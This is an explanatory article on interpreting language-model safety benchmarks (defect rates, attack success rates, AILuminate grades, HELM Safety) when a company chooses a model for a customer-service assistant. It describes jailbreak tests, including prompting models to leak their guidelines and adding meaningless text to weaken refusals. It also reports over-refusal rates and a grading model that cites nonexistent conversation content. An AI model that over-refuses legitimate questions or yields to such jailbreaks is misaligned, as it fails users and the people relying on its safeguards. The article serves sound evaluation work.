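# Using defect-rate benchmarks to choose a language model for a product

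## What a defect rate is and what it is asked to decide

A defect rate is the share of a language model's test responses that break a written rule, such as a rule against reproducing song lyrics or making claims that the source documents do not support. Companies that build products on language models use defect rates to compare models, often before any customer has seen the product. Calculating the rate takes a single division, but using it to make predictions about the product is much harder.

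Take a broadband company that wants an assistant for its website. Customers will ask about bills, outages and contract terms, and the assistant will answer from the company's help pages. The company has three candidate models, that is, three language models on which it could build the assistant, and a table of their defect rates (the figures here are invented):

| Rule broken | Model A | Model B | Model C |
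|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces song lyrics | 18% | 6% | 6% |
| States something its source does not support | 5% | 8% | 7% |
| Produces hateful or violent content | 2% | 2% | 1% |

The assistant will mostly answer from help pages, and Model A has the lowest defect rate in that row. Model C looks like the cautious choice because it has the lowest or joint lowest rate in the other two rows, but one of those covers song lyrics, which a broadband company's customers will rarely request. Whether the difference between 5% and 7% in the help-page row matters for this assistant depends on how the testers arrived at the two figures and on what the company builds around the model.

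### What goes into the number

A defect is a response that meets a written definition of unacceptable output. Magooda, Helyar and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms in Generative AI*, give one way to write such a definition: experts draw up a severity scale, say from 1 to 10 for violent content, and pick a point on it, such as 7, from which a response counts as a defect. The rate follows directly:

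defect rate = defective responses ÷ all responses in the test

Eighteen defects in 600 responses make a defect rate of 3%.

Microsoft's documentation for the evaluation tools on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, describes a scale from 0 to 7 for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. By default, a response fails if it scores above 3. For other risks, such as copyrighted text or insecure code, the tools report only whether they detected the problem. The defect rates in two rows of the same table can therefore be based on different kinds of rule.

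The choice of threshold determines which responses count as defects. On Microsoft's scale for hateful and unfair content, negative remarks about an individual that don't mention a social group score 2 to 3, while slurs against a group score 4 to 5. An assistant that called a customer a fool would probably pass. That is reasonable for a measure of hate, but it doesn't help a company whose main worry is rudeness. Microsoft advises customers to consider adjusting the threshold if some content is more sensitive in their field. Doing so changes the defect rate even though the model stays the same. Suppose that of 200 responses, 30 score 2 or 3, six score 4 or 5, four score 6 or 7, and the rest score lower. The defect rate is 20% at a threshold of 1, 5% at a threshold of 3, and 2% at a threshold of 5.

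The test set is the collection of prompts or simulated conversations on which testers measure the defect rate. In a simulated conversation, a second language model, called the simulated user, plays the customer. Safety test sets often consist of requests written to provoke a defect, so a 6% rate on such a set means that six in a hundred of those requests produced one, not that 6% of ordinary conversations will go wrong.

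A grader, either a person or (more and more often) another model, then decides which responses are defects. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates the criterion that testers care about, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response violates company policy, from the grader's verdict, which only approximates it. The reported rate comes from the verdicts, so if the grader makes more mistakes on one model's style of writing than on another's, the two reported rates will differ even where the models behave equally well.

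The table leaves out two quantities that are important to the broadband company. The first is exposure, which is how often the product receives requests that could lead to a given defect. Exposure is close to zero for lyrics and very high for statements about contract terms. The second is severity, which is how much harm a defect does when it occurs. A grader's severity score is a poor guide to this harm because it rates how extreme the text is. A reply that invents a right to cancel a contract without a fee is mild in tone but can cost a customer several hundred pounds.

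### The model and the product

The table describes models, but the company will release a product. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed the many competing definitions and settled on a simple distinction for today's neural networks. A model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system also includes other components, such as an interface for inputs and outputs. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added.

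"Product" here means the whole system a user interacts with. For the broadband assistant, that includes the model, the company's standing instructions to it, the help pages it retrieves, any tools it can use (to look up a bill, say), the chat window, and the procedure for handing over to a human agent. It also includes the guardrails, which are filters or rules outside the model that block or change what goes into or comes out of it. In its guidance, Microsoft also counts the users, the people the technology affects, and the setting in which it is used as parts of an AI system.

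The distinction has had legal consequences. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model, reasoning that the application's own components had elicited the output.

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes that testers can apply the safety benchmark AILuminate both to bare models and to systems that include moderation filters and guardrails. Two rates from the same benchmark may therefore describe a bare model in one case and a whole system in the other, and the company should find out which it is looking at. Even for a bare model, the rate depends partly on the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that an observed harm rate depends on the model together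 with how the testers try to provoke it, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker they assume and their sampling method. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

### Related measures that look the same

Many published defect rates go by other names. Microsoft's public leaderboard ranks models by attack success rate, which is roughly the share of attempts to provoke bad output that a grader judges successful. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the non-profit association MLCommons in which graders use a written standard to sort responses into violating and non-violating. The share of violating responses is a violation rate. Other tests record how often a model refuses harmful requests, but subtracting that rate from one does not necessarily give the failure rate.

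An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Testers send a model 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones. The model refuses 150 of the harmful requests, answers 30 innocuously (perhaps with a warning or an obvious joke), and gives defective answers to 20. It refuses 12 of the harmless requests and answers the other 188 acceptably. The testers then send each harmful request ten times, and 70 of the 200 draw at least one defective answer.

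| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect rate over the whole test | 20 defective responses | 400 responses | 5% |
| Violation rate on harmful requests | 20 defective responses | 200 responses | 10% |
| One minus the refusal rate | 50 responses that are not refusals | 200 responses | 25% |
| Attack success rate, ten tries | 70 requests with at least one defect | 200 requests | 35% |

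All four rows describe the same model. If the broadband company saw the 10% and the 25% in separate publications, attributed to different models, it could easily conclude that the first model was more than twice as safe.

The 25% is wrong because a model can fail to refuse a request without doing harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) observes that some graders count anything short of a refusal as a successful attack, while others require an answer with a realistic chance of doing damage. In the paper's example, a model asked for fake news writes a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. A grader that searches for refusal phrases finds none and records a successful attack. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, avoids this confusion by counting refusals and safe answers separately within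 a single non-harmful rate. It also separates refusals that the model writes from requests that the surrounding system blocks. A company needs that distinction if its own system will have different filters.

Chouldechova and colleagues stress that an attack success rate can count the goals an attacker reaches at least once, however many tries that takes. If a request produces a bad answer on 1% of tries, the chance of at least one bad answer in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. One-try and many-try rates measure different things, and neither can be converted into the other without the results for each request.

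None of the four measures counts the 12 harmless requests that the model refused. Refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. A model that refused everything would score 0% in every row of the table but would be useless to a customer with a broken router. Testers therefore measure over-refusal on a separate set of requests. *SafeCoT* (2025) calculates its correct-refusal rate over unsafe queries only and its correct-acceptance rate over safe queries only. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) pairs its harmful instructions with benign ones to check that a low violation rate does not come from refusing everything.

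### Four claims that a lower rate may support

Back at the broadband company, someone points to Model A's 5% for unsupported statements, against 7% for Model C, and says that A is the better choice. That remark could rest on any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The model failed less often on this test.
2. It will fail less often in this product.
3. Its failure rate in the product will be about this number.
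4. The product is safe enough to release.

Chouldechova and colleagues borrow a distinction from the study of medical trials that fits this list well. Claim 1 is descriptive because it concerns only what happened in the test. Claims 2 and 3 are inferential because they extend the result to cases outside the test. Claim 4 is evaluative, so it depends partly on what the company means by safe.

To support Claim 1, both models must be tested on the same prompts, with the same settings and number of tries, and the same grader must apply the same rule and threshold to both. Magooda and colleagues hold that rates from identical measurement sets support a comparison of two systems on the challenges in that set. They add that a rate of 0% means only that the system did not appear to fail any test in the set. The grader's mistakes can still distort the comparison, so people should check a sample of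 its verdicts for each model separately. A single overall accuracy figure could hide that the grader is harsher on Model C.

Claim 2 is the one that matters for choosing a model, and Magooda and colleagues come close to making it when they suggest that two of the three models they tested may suit products better than the third. Kaur lists three conditions for inferring behaviour in use from a test. First, there must be enough responses to tell a real difference from chance. With 100 responses per model, 5% against 7% is a gap of two responses, which a second run could well reverse. Second, the test inputs must represent what the product will receive. Third, good results must carry over to requests outside the test set, which they will not do if the model has only learned to pass the test items. The company has to add a condition about its own set-up, because the assistant will run with instructions,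 help pages and guardrails that the test may have lacked. A guardrail that catches most of Model C's unsupported statements but few of Model A's would reverse their order. The most direct evidence would come from comparing the models again in the intended set-up, on questions from the company's own customers.

Claim 2 is only about the order of the models, so it is easier to support than Claim 3. A test can be far harsher than real life and still rank two models correctly, provided the harshness affects both in the same way. To support Claim 3, the company has to remove the harshness or correct for it. Suppose the 5% comes from deliberately awkward questions, one customer question in ten is as awkward as those, and the model never fails on the rest. The rate in the product would then be 0.5%. If customers' questions are more awkward than the testers', the rate could exceed 5%. A grader that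 is equally lenient on every model has little effect on a ranking, but it makes every absolute figure too low. Magooda and colleagues therefore treat all their rates as relative measurements and warn against using them to estimate the absolute likelihood of harm.

Supporting Claim 3 requires a sample that matches the real mix of requests, a grader whose errors are known, and a check against what happens in use. Before release, a company with records of past conversations can try deployment simulation, which means regenerating the responses in those conversations with the candidate model and counting the defects. After release, it can count defects in production.

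An accurate defect rate would still leave Claim 4 open. If the assistant handles 40,000 conversations a month and makes an unsupported statement in 0.5% of them, 200 conversations a month are affected. The company may tolerate these errors if they concern a shop's opening hours, but they are more serious if they mislead customers about their right to cancel. The company therefore needs to know the exposure and severity for each kind of defect, and to estimate how many defects guardrails or staff will catch before they cause harm. It also needs the over-refusal rate, since failing to answer a customer's question about an outage is a problem too. Someone must then decide how much harm is acceptable, which no test can determine, and even the best of three candidates may still be unfit for release.

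Ghosh and colleagues built their benchmark partly to inform decisions like this one, but they write that no evaluation system can guarantee safety and that different deployments may have different hazard profiles. Microsoft tells its customers to run their own evaluations whichever model they choose, and to have a human decision-maker review the results before the application goes live.

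## How a defect rate is produced: Microsoft's comparison of three models

In October 2023, Magooda and colleagues at Microsoft published a method for testing language models with other language models. One model plays a user and talks to the model being tested, and another grades the transcript. The researchers accepted that human reviewers may pick up more nuance, but argued that testing had to be automated to keep pace with the release of new models. They tried the method on three models. Microsoft later used it in reports on its own models, and now offers customers tools that work similarly.

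### Writing the test

Most of the human work comes before any model runs. For each harm, experts write conversation templates, lists of parameters to fill the gaps in them, a definition of the harm with examples, and a rule for deciding which results count as defects.

A template specifies the role the simulated user plays and what to ask for. In one example, the user plays a man using a chatbot to search the web. He must mention that he has read about a topic, then ask for more information about it in the following turns. The parameters supply his name (John), the chatbot's name (ZBot) and the topic, such as the Champions League schedule or a 2007 Chevrolet pickup. One template and five topics make five sets of instructions, so a team can build a large test set from a few templates and long lists of parameter values.

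In the three-model comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 simulated the user. The candidate model replied to each message, and each finished conversation counted as one sample. The software works with any candidate that accepts and returns text, so a team can run the same test on a bare model or a complete chatbot with its filters in place.

Each sample is a whole conversation, so the defect rate is the share of conversations that contain a defect, which can differ from the share of responses that are defective. A model that gives one defective reply in every ten-reply conversation has a defect rate of 100% per conversation but 10% per response. Rates from two sources are directly comparable only if both are per conversation or both are per response.

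The model that simulates the user is also a weak point. Magooda and colleagues warn that it may not behave as real users do, and that it may fail to reproduce how some demographic groups write, which would make the test underestimate harm to those groups. The broadband company's customers type on their phones, lose patience and paste in half a bill. A test in which the simulated user writes polite, complete sentences is a poor guide to how the assistant will handle them.

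### Grading the transcripts

GPT-4 also graded the samples. It received the experts' definition of the harm and some graded examples, then wrote a score and a reason for each sample. Since GPT-4 can misread a transcript, the team compares its judgments with people's while developing the guidelines for each harm. Magooda and colleagues give figures for only one of these checks, on groundedness, which is whether an answer follows from the documents the model received.

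For this check, the candidate had instructions to answer only from those documents, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the answer followed logically from the documents, and a 1 meant that it was false according to them. The scores in between were for answers that the documents neither proved nor disproved. If the broadband company's assistant invents a right to cancel and the help pages don't mention cancellation, that answer belongs in the middle of the scale, and a rule that counted only scores of 1 as defects would miss it.

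People and GPT-4 scored the same 266 examples. Their scores were identical for 60% of the examples, within one point of each other for 80.5%, and within two points for 93.6%. The last figure is easy to reach on a five-point scale, since a grader that gave every answer a 3 would be within two points every time. The scores were at least two points apart on about 52 examples. Two points is the difference between an answer that follows from the documents and one that nobody can verify from them.

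A defect rate depends on how often people and GPT-4 put an answer on the same side of the threshold, which none of these figures measures. If answers scoring 3 or less are defects, a disagreement between 3 and 4 changes the count, but one between 1 and 3 does not. Magooda and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and say they would need to know how well people agree with one another before deciding what level of agreement is acceptable.

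GPT-4 also sometimes gave different results when the team graded the same sample more than once, so they added an option to repeat the grading (five or seven times, for example) and keep the most common verdict. Voting removes much of the random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that GPT-4 makes consistently. Suppose GPT-4 has a 20% chance of misjudging a particular sample on each run, and the runs are independent. The majority of five runs will then be wrong about 6% of the time. But if the chance of misjudging the sample is 80%, perhaps because the guidelines are ambiguous, the majority will be wrong about 94% of the time.

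### Choosing the threshold

Once every sample has a severity score, the team counts those above the threshold:

defect rate = |{x ∈ samples : score(x) > threshold}| ÷ |samples|

The vertical bars mean "the number of". The threshold itself is partly a policy decision for the organisation that is building the product, and it can determine which of two models looks better. Here are some invented scores for two models on a scale from 0 to 7, with 200 samples each:

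| Severity score | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 160 | 180 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 |
| 4–5 | 8 | 10 |
| 6–7 | 2 | 6 |

With a threshold of 1, Model X has a defect rate of 20% and Model Y has 10%. With a threshold of 3, the rates are 5% and 8%, so the order reverses. This happens because Model X produces more mild defects, while Model Y produces more severe ones. Which ranking a company should use depends on whether mild defects would harm its customers. A company that receives rates at only one threshold can't tell that the order could change, so it's worth asking for the full distribution of scores.

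Even the wording of the rule can change which model has the lower defect rate. The formula counts scores above the threshold, but the example in Magooda and colleagues' text counts any score of 7 or more. For Models X and Y, "above 3" gives defect rates of 5% and 8%, while "3 or more" gives 15% and 9%. Someone could describe either rule as having a threshold of 3.

### The three models

Magooda and colleagues withheld the names of the three models that they compared. In the jailbreak tests, the simulated user tried to get the model to break its rules, for instance by revealing the guidelines it was working under. These were the defect rates:

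| Test | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.37% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Violent content | 17.7% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| Hateful or unfair content | 14.9% | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| Songs | 45.8% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Books | 2.75% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| News | 9.6% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Jailbreak: adult content | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Jailbreak: illegal persuasion | 4.1% | 4% | 4% |
| Jailbreak: leaked guidelines | 79.4% | 51.5% | 53% |

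Model 1 compares badly with the other two models on songs, news and leaked guidelines. Its defect rate is about two and a half times theirs for songs and almost nine times theirs for news. The three models are close on sexual, violent and hateful content, where the largest gap is 1.7 percentage points. Model 1 does better on books, with half the defect rate of the others.

Magooda and colleagues conclude from these results that Models 2 and 3 may suit products better than Model 1. They say the two models reproduce less protected content and expose their guidelines less often, but they don't discuss the exception for books. Their conclusion is reasonable for a general chatbot whose users ask for lyrics and news stories. But a company making a study aid for novels would care most about the books row, where Model 1 looks best.

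For the broadband company, the songs row is almost irrelevant. Leaked guidelines would matter if the assistant's instructions contained something confidential, but the company could keep confidential material out of them. The company most needs a test of groundedness, which the comparison leaves out. The only published figures on GPT-4's accuracy as a grader are for groundedness, so there are none for how well it recognises a song lyric or a hateful remark.

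The table also omits over-refusal and sample sizes. The rates of 2.75% and 5.5% for books could come from 11 and 22 defects in 400 conversations, or from 3 and 6 defects in 109, which would be much weaker evidence of a difference. Models 2 and 3 have identical rates in five of the nine rows. Magooda and colleagues say of the songs, books and news rows that the test may need more or better material to bring out differences between the two. The models may also be closely related versions, but readers can't check this without the names. They also can't check whether GPT-4 was one of the candidates, in which case it would have been grading its own answers.

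The results support the narrower conclusion that, on these tests and as scored by GPT-4, Model 1 reproduced songs and news more often and was easier to prompt into revealing its guidelines. This helps a developer see what to fix. Magooda and colleagues also recommend the method for comparing remedies and tracking known defects over time. A team using Model 3 could rewrite its instructions, run the same test again and see whether the 53% fell.

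### Is the measured rate a lower bound?

Magooda and colleagues say that their rates are only relative and can't be used to estimate absolute risk. They also write that the amount of harmful content they measure should count as a lower bound on the real amount. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a lower bound is a claim about the absolute amount.

Their reason is that calling a harmful text harmless probably has worse consequences than the opposite mistake. That justifies caution when acting on a low rate, but it doesn't show which mistake GPT-4 makes more often. The paper contains evidence of both mistakes. GPT-4 may overlook kinds of harm that it tends to produce itself, and the team also saw it justify reported defects by citing nonexistent parts of the conversation.

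The measured rate is a lower bound on the true defect rate only if the grader's misses outnumber its false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain a real defect, and GPT-4 misses 10 of them but wrongly flags 40 of the 950 harmless transcripts, an error rate of only about 4%. It would then flag 80 transcripts in total, giving a measured rate of 8% when the true rate is 5%.

The claim is weaker still for a product, because the simulated users were pursuing topics that experts had linked to a harm. For example, there is no reason to expect at least 17.9% of the broadband assistant's conversations to contain song lyrics. The claim is easier to defend if it is about the kinds of harm rather than their frequency. A test can find only the harms for which somebody has written a template, so a product may well have other defects that the test misses.

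### Thresholds in the Phi reports

Microsoft then applied the method to Phi-3, a family of small language models. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) cites the 2023 paper as the source of its safety benchmark and compares Phi-3 with models from other companies, including Mistral, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3. GPT-4 again played the user and graded the conversations, this time scoring their severity from 0 to 7. Each defect rate is named for its threshold, so DR-1 is the share of samples that score 1 or more, and DR-3 is the share that score 3 or more.

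Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, explain how Microsoft used these rates and give the same results for the models below, shown here as percentages:

| Test | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-small | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party content (DR-1) | 24.0% | 25.3% | 56.2% | 38.3% | 37.3% |
| Harmful content, continuation (DR-3) | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
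| Harmful content, summarisation (DR-3) | 10.0% | 11.0% | 22.3% | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| Jailbreak (DR-1) | 12.3% | 10.7% | 15.6% | 11.4% | 13.0% |

The labels show that Phi-3-mini's 24.0% and 0.7% come from different thresholds and should not be compared. However, Microsoft published results at only one threshold for each test, so readers can't check whether the models would rank in the same order at a different one.

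The two middle rows share a threshold and cover the same kinds of harmful content, but the simulated user asks the model to generate harmful content in the continuation test and to summarise harmful content in the summarisation test. Phi-3-mini's defect rate is 0.7% on continuation and 10.0% on summarisation. Llama 3 does worse than Phi-3-mini on continuation and better on summarisation. If the broadband company wanted a second tool to summarise complaints, some of them abusive, the summarisation row would be the better guide.

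Microsoft also used these tests while developing Phi-3. Haider and colleagues describe a cycle in which one team trained and measured a new version, a separate team tried to provoke harmful output from the most promising versions, and the findings went into the next round of training. Defect rates suit this work because every version is tested the same way. But using them during development makes the comparison with other companies' models less even, because Microsoft chose its versions of Phi-3 partly by their results on these benchmarks, whereas Google and Meta presumably did not choose Gemma and Llama 3 that way. Phi-3 may therefore have an advantage here that it would not have on an unfamiliar test. Haider and colleagues caution that no single set of metrics captures all of a model's risks, and they tell developers to run their own evaluations for their own uses.

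Microsoft also reports over-refusal rates, which were missing in 2023, using a public set of 250 safe prompts. Phi-3-small, which had the lowest rate for continuing harmful content, refused 66 of these prompts (26.4%), while Llama 3 refused six (2.4%). Someone choosing a model by the continuation rate alone would pick Phi-3-small and could get an assistant that refuses many legitimate questions.

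Microsoft used the same labels for its next model, Phi-4, at the end of that year. According to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Phi-4 had lower defect rates than Mistral, Gemma and Llama 3 for third-party content (12.1%) and jailbreaks (7.3%), but a higher rate than all three for continuing harmful content (3.6%). The report names GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as the simulated user and grader, whereas the Phi-3 reports name GPT-4. Yet the defect rates for Gemma, Llama 3 and the original Mistral 7B are identical to those in the Phi-3 reports, which suggests that Microsoft reused the old results. If so, Phi-4 may have faced a different simulated user and grader from the other models, which would undermine the comparison.

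### The tools that customers can use

Customers have been able to run tests of this kind since March 2024. *Introducing AI-assisted Risk and Safety evaluations in Azure AI Foundry* (Minsoo, 2024) describes a similar process. Microsoft supplies prompt templates and parameters, a simulated user talks to the customer's application, and another model scores the responses. The customer chooses a threshold, and the software calculates the share of results above it. Customers can also supply their own prompts and responses, so the broadband company could test the assistant on questions about bills and contracts.

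Microsoft says that in the current tools, a response that scores exactly 3 passes at the default threshold of 3. The same response would count as a defect under DR-3, so the default corresponds to DR-4 in the Phi-3 reports' notation. The invented Model X has a defect rate of 5% under DR-4 and 15% under DR-3.

The evidence on the current grader is also limited. Microsoft had people and the grading model score 500 short English texts for each type of risk. It reports that their scores approximately matched at a high rate for sexual and self-harm content and at lower rates for violence and hate, but it gives no percentages. The people and the model followed somewhat different guidelines, especially for hate. Each text was a single exchange, so Microsoft says it needs further experiments to find out whether the results hold for longer conversations. For copyrighted text, the tools now use a separate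 detection service, so a new result for songs would not be comparable with the 17.9% from 2023.

*Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) contains a comparison made with these tools. Microsoft first ran adversarial conversations about violence, sex, self-harm and hate, then repeated them with known jailbreaks added to the simulated user's prompts. The rates below are averages over the four categories:

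| Model | Without jailbreaks | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini | 3.75% | 1.25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.25% | 5.25% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 4.25% | 14% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, have the same defect rate without jailbreaks. With jailbreaks, Qwen's rate is more than two and a half times as high. Phi-4-Mini's rate falls because, according to Microsoft, the model seems to recognise jailbreaks and becomes more likely to refuse. Anyone can paste a jailbreak into the chat window on a public website, so the broadband company would have good reason to look at the second column, even though most of its customers will never try one.

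The company could also run this test itself, but it would have to distinguish between two measures. The rates in the second column are ordinary defect rates, the share of responses that contained harmful content. The "jailbreak defect" that Minsoo describes is the share of cases in which adding a jailbreak raised the severity score. A case in which the score rose from 0 to 1 would count towards it, while one that scored 6 both times would not.

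## How published comparisons guide model selection

The broadband company could run tests like these on every model it might use, but it would be quicker to start with published results. Microsoft includes such results in Foundry's model catalogue, where customers can sort models by quality, safety, estimated cost or speed, compare up to three side by side, and deploy one. A Microsoft training course teaches developers to choose models this way. Vendors can also quote their AILuminate grades in advertising if they follow MLCommons' rules, which include stating the language, the benchmark version and the date they looked up the grade.

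These materials show how publishers expect buyers to use the comparisons, but they aren't evidence of how companies choose. A company may pick the model at the top of a safety ranking, or it may have already chosen a supplier because of price or an existing contract and look at the safety scores only to check for anything alarming. It would take surveys or interviews with buyers to find out which is more common.

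### What Foundry's safety ranking measures

Microsoft added the safety ranking in June 2025. It is based on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, weapons, harassment and copyright violations (Liu, 2025, *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*). HarmBench's graders judge the answers, and Microsoft ranks the models by attack success rate, so a lower rate is better.

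The term is misleading here, because Microsoft doesn't attack the models. According to its documentation as of spring 2026, Microsoft sends the HarmBench requests without any attack strategy and with Foundry's guardrails switched off. The ranking therefore measures how a model without those guardrails responds to openly harmful requests, not to jailbreaks.

An experiment from 2024 shows how much this can matter. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, a Stanford project that runs the same safety tests on many models, gave nine models the HarmBench requests in two forms. One form was direct, and the other had been altered by an automated method that adds a string of text, meaningless to people, to weaken the model's refusals. These are the results for four of the nine, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is safer:

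| Model | Direct requests | Altered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.879 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.913 | 0.625 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.765 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.727 | 0.630 |

Scores for the nine models fell by about 26% on average, but unevenly. Claude 3 Haiku dropped from second place to fourth, while Llama 3 8B rose from sixth to third. Someone choosing between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini would have picked a different model depending on which column they used.

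Foundry also has rankings for particular purposes, and some of their names are easy to misread. The toxicity ranking measures how well a model recognises toxic text, which is useful for choosing a content filter but doesn't show how often the model writes such text. The ranking for sensitive domains uses the WMDP test to measure what a model knows about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, so a high score is a bad sign. Microsoft leaves its default guardrails on for this test, but they probably make little difference because they screen for violence, self-harm, sexual content and hate rather than dangerous technical knowledge.

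The groundedness ranking uses TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether a model gives truthful answers to general questions. Despite its name, the ranking doesn't measure what the broadband company needs to know, which is whether a model keeps to the help pages it receives.

A chart plots each model's safety against its quality. Liu suggests looking for either the safest model at a given level of quality or the highest-quality model that meets a given safety threshold. Higher scores are better on both measures, unlike attack success rates, where lower is better. A safety score of 0.9 and an attack success rate of 10% could therefore be the same result.

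The quality index averages eight tests. One of them, tau2_telecom, tests tool use in telecoms support, which is close to the broadband assistant's job, but it counts for no more than the chemistry test. The company would learn more from the tau2_telecom result than from the index.

Microsoft advises buyers to consider safety alongside quality, especially for applications that customers use. It also warns that benchmarks can make models look safer or less safe than they are in use. Liu claims only that HarmBench gives a high-level picture of safety trends.

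### Grades that depend on other models

AILuminate gives each system a grade instead of a rank. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists twelve hazards. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass destruction. Five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy and intellectual property. The other two are sexual content and specialised advice, which covers medical, legal, financial and electoral advice without a disclaimer. Misquoting the broadband company's contract terms would not clearly fall under any of them.

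The official test has 1,000 hidden prompts for each hazard in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, which describes version 1.1. MLCommons still labels the published grades v1.0, but the grading scale is the same:

| Grade | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
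| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

The reference rate comes from what Ghosh and colleagues call accessible models, which have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons takes the two that do best on the benchmark and uses the higher of their violation rates. Every grade except Excellent therefore depends on how well those two models did.

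The grade boundaries in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft companion to the safety benchmark, are 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, with Excellent at 0.1%. They imply a reference rate of about 15.4%. Suppose a system has a violation rate of 10% on that test, and two better small models then come out one after the other. In this example, only the 15.4% comes from MLCommons:

| | Two best accessible models | Reference rate | Range for Good | System's grade at 10% |
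|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 12% and 15.4% | 15.4% | 7.7% to 23.1% | Good |
| After the first new model | 6% and 12% | 12% | 6% to 18% | Good |
| After the second new model | 5% and 6% | 6% | 3% to 9% | Fair |

The system's grade falls from Good to Fair even though its violation rate hasn't changed. Ghosh and colleagues want the standard to rise in this way as small models improve. Grades from different releases may therefore not be comparable, and a buyer's policy of accepting only models graded Good or better may become stricter without anyone rewriting it.

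The grades also leave out a lot of detail. With a reference rate of 15.4%, systems at 8% and 23% are both rated Good, although the second has almost three times as many violations. A system at 7.6% is rated Very Good, although its rate is almost the same as the 8% system's.

Grader errors can also move a system across a grade boundary. Ghosh and colleagues say that AILuminate's graders are designed to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many acceptable responses. They argue that this matters less for grades because the same graders evaluate the reference models. That helps, but the errors don't cancel out completely. Suppose the true violation rates are 2% for a system and 4% for the reference, which would make the system Very Good. If the graders catch every violation but also flag 5% of acceptable responses, the measured rates become 6.9% and 8.8%. The ratio rises from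 0.5 to 0.78, and the grade falls to Good. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a result's margin of error can span more than one grade.

Grades can also differ between languages. In the English results, the small model Gemma 2 9b is Very Good and Mistral Large with output moderation is Good. In the French results that MLCommons published, the grades are reversed. The prompts differ between the languages, and the reference rates may too, so a reader can't tell from the grades alone why they reversed. A company with French-speaking customers should look at the French results.

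Ghosh and colleagues designed the overall grade to help people without technical training answer questions such as "Should I buy this system?" But MLCommons tells buyers not to rely on AILuminate alone. It says a good grade means a system presents no more risk than the reference within the scope of the test, "not that it is risk free". It also says the results have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a weakness, but a good one shows only that the test found none. A Poor grade is therefore a stronger reason to reject a model than a Very Good grade is to buy one. AILuminate also doesn't measure usefulness, although MLCommons thinks a system that scored well by being useless would be an outlier.

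### What an average can hide

HELM Safety averages a model's scores from five tests, each on a scale from 0 to 1, without using a reference model. One test is HarmBench. SimpleSafetyTests contains obviously dangerous requests, BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and AnthropicRedTeam contains people's attempts to provoke harmful answers. XSTest mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, so a model loses marks for refusing safe requests.

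The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives the scores for six models in November 2025. The middle column below is the average of the four tests other than HarmBench, calculated from those scores:

| Model | HarmBench | Other four tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
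| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Almost all of the difference between the models comes from HarmBench. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be level with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The overall scores also make the gaps look small. For example, Grok-4 scored 0.84 overall despite scoring 0.40 on one of the five tests.

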